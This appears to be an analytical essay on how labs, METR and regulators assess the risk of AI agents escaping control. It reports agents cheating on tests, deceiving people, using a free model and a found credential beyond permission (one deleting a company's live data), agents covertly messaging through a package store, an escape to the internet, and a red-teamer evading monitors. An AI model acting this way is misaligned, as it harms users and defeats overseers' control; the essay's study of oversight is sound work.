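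METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges used to judge agents' means. Agents completed software projects that would take experts days or weeks, as long as they could easily check their own progress. They did much worse at strategy, stealth and anticipating an opponent. In one example from 80,000 Hours, Claude Opus 4.7 had $5,000 and four days on the internet to make as much money as it could, and it earned nothing in four runs. In another, a METR researcher collected 16 effective and 16 ineffective plans for getting past Anthropic's monitoring, and Anthropic's best internal models could hardly tell them apart. But this test was small. A model that judged 60% of plans correctly would get about 19 of the 32 right, and random guessing would do at least that well about one time in five.

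To assess motive, METR looked at publicly reported incidents, incidents that companies disclosed privately, and cheating in its own tests. It gave little weight to staged demonstrations of misalignment. Agents with hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the task or appear to have finished it. When METR made one programming task hard enough, Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had done something egregious to gain lasting power. Agents can still have an ordinary reason to seek more resources. In one case, the account for the AI model that Opus 4.6 was supposed to use had run out of credit, so it searched the internet for a free model and used that.

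The evidence on opportunity is mixed. The companies' monitors caught many cases of harmful behavior, but their quality varied, and they could be disabled or fooled. David Rein of METR spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing a misaligned model, and got past the existing monitors with modest effort. Nobody monitored his notes and planning, though, and METR thinks the monitors would have caught him almost immediately if they had read them. The most advanced models still have to write out their reasoning to do hard tasks, so monitors can read their plans. Rein also expected a model that did get past the monitors to last a few days, or weeks at most, because doing anything important would take many actions.

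METR concluded that agents at the time plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments. It also concluded that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one running against a determined effort to shut it down. These limits depend heavily on the agents' poor judgment, which AI companies are trying hard to improve. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months.

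### What the companies could withhold

The companies had no right to approve the public report, and METR considers this an improvement on earlier arrangements. But each company could silently leave the pilot any time before it approved the release of its own information. The companies could also redact or anonymize that information, and METR noted this only where it judged the redactions highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. METR acknowledges that its work depends on good relations with the companies. It tried not to invite comparisons between them, and it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were hard to defend and not very relevant.

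Allowing companies to leave such an exercise silently can mislead the public even if every published sentence is true. Suppose ten companies join, three have serious weaknesses, and two of those three withdraw when they see their results. Readers would then see one weak company among eight, when the true figure is three in ten.

The findings also aged quickly. METR published them on May 19, two months after the window closed. A week before publication, OpenAI's agents had begun leaving each other notes in the package store. METR designed the exercise to be repeated regularly and tentatively planned another round for late 2026, but it had apparently not published one by early December. Meanwhile, METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce started assessments inside OpenAI in November, under rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase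 of embedded assessments* (2026).

### How Anthropic reached "low"

Companies also assess themselves. Anthropic published its 186-page *Risk Report* in August 2026. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, an outsider's guide to it, the report covers misaligned models, automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's argument about misalignment consists of eight claims, which answer the following questions.

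| Question | Anthropic's answer |
|---|---|
| Could the models do serious harm covertly? | They are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities |
| How much harm would the known misalignment do? | Expected harm is low |
| Could severe misalignment pervade a model's behavior without anyone knowing? | Very unlikely |
| Could unknown severe misalignment appear only in certain situations? | Expected harm is low |
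| Would safeguards prevent a catastrophe from known or situation-dependent misalignment? | Likely |
| Would they prevent one from unknown pervasive misalignment? | Somewhat likely |
| Has Anthropic considered the right threats? | Sufficiently |
| Could somebody have made a model misaligned on purpose? | The risk is low |

The weakest answer is "somewhat likely", for safeguards against a model whose misalignment is both pervasive and unknown. For that threat, the argument therefore relies mainly on the claim that such a model is very unlikely to exist. Anthropic bases this claim on its experience with earlier models, experiments in which it deliberately trained models badly, a review of how it trained the present ones, and tests of their alignment. It concludes from each of these that such a model is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", and from all four together that it is "very unlikely".

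An assessor can combine weaker pieces of evidence into a stronger conclusion if the pieces are independent. Suppose an assessor starts with even odds that a model is misaligned, and each of four findings is three times as likely if the model is well aligned. If the findings are independent, they lower the chance of misalignment to 1 in 82. But if all four depend on tests that a misaligned model would recognize and pass, they may be worth no more than one finding, which would leave the chance at 1 in 4. Anthropic lists as a limitation of its argument that models may recognize tests more often than it believes. It also warns that abilities and tendencies could change suddenly as models grow.

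*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) called the risk "very low, but not fully negligible". In August 2026 the company raised its estimate to "low" because of the cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). When it released Mythos 5.1, Anthropic attributed the change to greater uncertainty. Uncertainty alone can justify a higher rating. If a company that had put a risk at 0.1% now sees a 10% chance that the true figure is 5%, its average estimate rises to about 0.6%, even though it still thinks 0.1% is probably right.

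Anthropic rated the risk from Mythos 5.2 "low" again in November. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) labels the relevant part of the company's system card (its published account of a model's tests) a "delta", so Anthropic seems to have judged what had changed since an earlier assessment rather than rebuilding the whole argument. Mythos 5.2's low failure rate in the weakened sandbox supports the rating, but less strongly because the model often suspected it was being tested.

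Assessing only the changes saves work when models come out every few weeks, but small increases in risk can add up unnoticed. If each of ten updates raises the risk by 20%, the final model is about six times as risky as the original model. An assessor can prevent this by comparing every model with the original risk limit as well as with its predecessor.

### OpenAI's reviews and safety cases

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* sets out the company's safeguards from training to release. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news article about the document, a model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage. The review covers both the model and the safeguards around it.

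| Stage | Who uses the model | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers, in isolated environments | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Employees, for real work | Alignment, automatic filters and monitoring |
| External deployment | Customers and the public | Alignment, automatic filters and investigation after the fact |

OpenAI considers internal deployment a major change in risk because the model can then reach the internet and the company's source code and internal messages. Beforehand, staff test the model's alignment and how easily they can monitor it. For example, they replay records of past coding work to see what the new model does. An internal Safety Advisory Group may check the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. If the evidence is insufficient, OpenAI can stop training or hold back a release.

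OpenAI wants to base such decisions on safety cases, a method from aviation and nuclear power. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026) describes them as "comprehensive, structured, evidence-based arguments about risk" and argues that developers should have to document safety in a structured way before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. A safety case starts with a claim, such as "agents in this training run cannot reach the internet". It then divides the claim into parts that people can check, each of which needs its own evidence: the sandbox blocks outgoing traffic, the surrounding network blocks whatever gets through, and staff will notice and stop anything that passes both.

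A safety case lets a critic point to the exact step that fails, which a list of test results does not. But a safety case can look complete and still leave out an important path to failure. Before July, an argument about OpenAI's isolation of its agents could have covered every direct connection between them and overlooked the store of software packages that they all used. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aircraft, because new and complex behavior emerges with each increase in ability.

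OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document for legal purposes, sorts models into three tiers for loss of control. A Tier 1 model can finish complex tasks but falls short of human experts, and deceives only when testers push it to. A Tier 2 model works about as well as an expert and can reliably evade several kinds of detection. A Tier 3 model outperforms the best experts and is so stealthy that monitoring can no longer rule out an escape from control.

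To decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, OpenAI reviews these tiers, adds a safety margin and makes what it calls a "holistic judgment". It also records why the risk is acceptable and which foreseeable changes would undermine that reason. This is good practice because staff can then tell when an approval no longer holds. However, a tier describes what a model can do, so it is of limited use for judging one deployment. The same model has the same tier in a sealed test and in a company that has left a connection open.

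### Looking for unsafe interactions without probabilities

Hazard analysis is suited to cases where failure rates are unknown. It identifies how an accident could happen and what would have to be true to prevent it, without needing a probability for each step, as probabilistic risk assessment does. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) draws on a version called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which starts from the premise that accidents often come from unsafe interactions between parts that each work as designed.

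Analysts first name the losses they want to prevent, such as damage to a stranger's computers. They then draw a diagram of who controls what, which commands each controller can give and what information each controller gets back. They check each command for four ways it could be unsafe. The table shows this check for one command, "stop the agents", mostly using events at OpenAI.

| How the command can be unsafe | Example |
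|---|---|
| Nobody gives it when it is needed | On June 27, staff on call advised against stopping the run in which agents were using the message board |
| Somebody gives it when it does harm | Hypothetical: staff halt an agent that is halfway through changing customers' records |
| It comes too late | In September, an agent in training that had reached the internet kept running for over two hours after people began to review the alarm |
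| It ends too soon | On July 7, OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests without understanding how agents had used the store |

Finally, the analysts look for causes. In July, the leaders handling the outage did not know that the agents had been communicating, so they had no reason to keep the tests closed. The remedy is to require whoever can restart the tests to find out what the agents were doing before restarting them. This requirement is worthwhile whether the chance of such a mistake is 1% or 20%.

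STPA would also lead analysts to examine the package store, which accepted and delivered files as its designers intended. But they would find the danger only if their diagram showed that agents could write to the store as well as read from it. The method can also produce more questions than anyone can act on. Ten controllers with five commands each give 200 combinations to consider, and the method does not rank them. A company could use hazard analysis to find possible paths to failure, then spend its limited testing time on the failures that would be hardest to reverse.

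### Warning levels and rules for stopping

Hazard analysis happens before a deployment starts. Once agents are running, people need a way to decide how seriously to take what they see. One way is the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) scale, which has warning levels from 0 to 5. IST could put the Hugging Face attack and two other disclosures at Level 2 without estimating any probability.

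Such a scale rates events that have already happened, so it cannot rate a deployment in which nothing has gone wrong yet. Its levels are also broad, so the attack by about 700 agents shares a level with much smaller incidents. Levels help most when a company decides in advance what response each one requires, because staff deciding under pressure have reasons to wait.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a rule of this kind, which the company adopted after the July attack. When the company's monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

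The escape on September 20 was an early test of the new arrangements. The alarm came quickly, but according to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI did not stop the job until two and a half hours after a person began to review the case. If the alarm counted as a likely breach of a critical boundary, this was about five times as long as the rule allows. The system that now stops a model within 35 seconds of an order does not shorten the time people take to give that order. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the models it covers, which gives a company under competitive pressure a reason to monitor less.

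### What the law requires

Laws have begun to require some of these assessments. The EU's Code of Practice treats loss of control as a systemic risk, so companies that sign it must assess and reduce that risk. In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) compare the Code with California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, and find that all three deal with a developer's own use of its models, at least to some extent. The wording they quote shows that 80,000 Hours was wrong to claim that the transparency laws cover a model only once its developer starts to sell it.

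The California and New York laws, which have nearly identical text, require large developers to publish a framework that explains how they assess and manage catastrophic risk, including the risk that a model used internally gets around oversight. Developers must review whether their safeguards are adequate when they decide to release a model or to "use it extensively internally". They must also report on the risks of internal use every three months or on another reasonable schedule.

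Reports of serious incidents have separate deadlines. California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's law, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, gives developers 72 hours, as The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* in November. The European deadline is 2 to 15 days, depending on severity.

The two state laws leave the content of the framework almost entirely to the developer. A company has to describe its practices and follow its own framework, but Delaney and colleagues point out that the laws set no minimum standard for it. A developer can therefore comply fully with a weak framework, and promising more gives it more ways to break the law. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) note that new laws increasingly treat these frameworks as a way to hold companies accountable.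 They graded 12 frameworks on 65 criteria to see what each company had actually committed to.

The EU Code is more specific and defines "use" to include use by the developer. Companies that sign it must protect against models that copy themselves out of the company's systems or sabotage its work, and they must tell the European AI Office how they use a model to develop, oversee or test other models. But the Code binds only its signatories. Other developers have to show by other means that they comply with the AI Act, which does not state explicitly whether it covers internal use.

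### Model, company or use

Each of these assessments attaches to something different, and each has gaps as a result.

| Assessment or rule | What it attaches to | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| METR's *Frontier Risk Report* | A company's internal agents during one period | Whatever changes afterward |
| Anthropic's risk reports | Particular models, used inside or outside the company | The details of one customer's setup |
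| OpenAI's safety reviews | A model's move to the next stage | Wider use or new permissions within a stage |
| OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* | Models that the law covers, mainly after release | Much of the company's internal use |
| EU Code of Practice | A signatory's models and how it uses them | Developers that have not signed |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | A large developer's framework and its models | Dangers that a weak framework ignores |

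Internal use is the most worrying gap. Anthropic argues in its August report that its own use of its models is more likely than customers' use to lead to a catastrophe caused by misalignment. Agents working inside a developer have its model weights and chips within reach, and outsiders see little of what they do. Yet OpenAI applies its *Frontier Governance Framework* to internal use only "in some cases", where a model might circumvent oversight. The July attack began in a test of unreleased models, and it is unclear whether testing a model counts as using it "extensively".

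Periodic reports can also miss the whole time a model is in internal use before its announcement. Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview internally from February 24, 2026, and announced it on April 7, six weeks later. If a company reports every 13 weeks, the chance that a reporting date falls within a given six-week period is only about 46%. Delaney and colleagues propose that developers write a new report whenever they start to use a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, and explain why this is safe. They organize the evidence by means, motive and opportunity, as METR does. They would also cover misuse by employees, in a confidential annex for regulators.

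Customers' deployments receive even less individual attention. None of the assessments in the table would have examined PocketOS, where an agent found an unprotected token and deleted the company's live data. Anthropic could measure how often its model uses credentials it comes across, but it could not know that this customer had left such a powerful one in a file. PocketOS could check its files but had no good way to measure the model's tendencies. Estimating the risk of that deployment would have taken both pieces of information, and none of these rules requires anyone to combine them.
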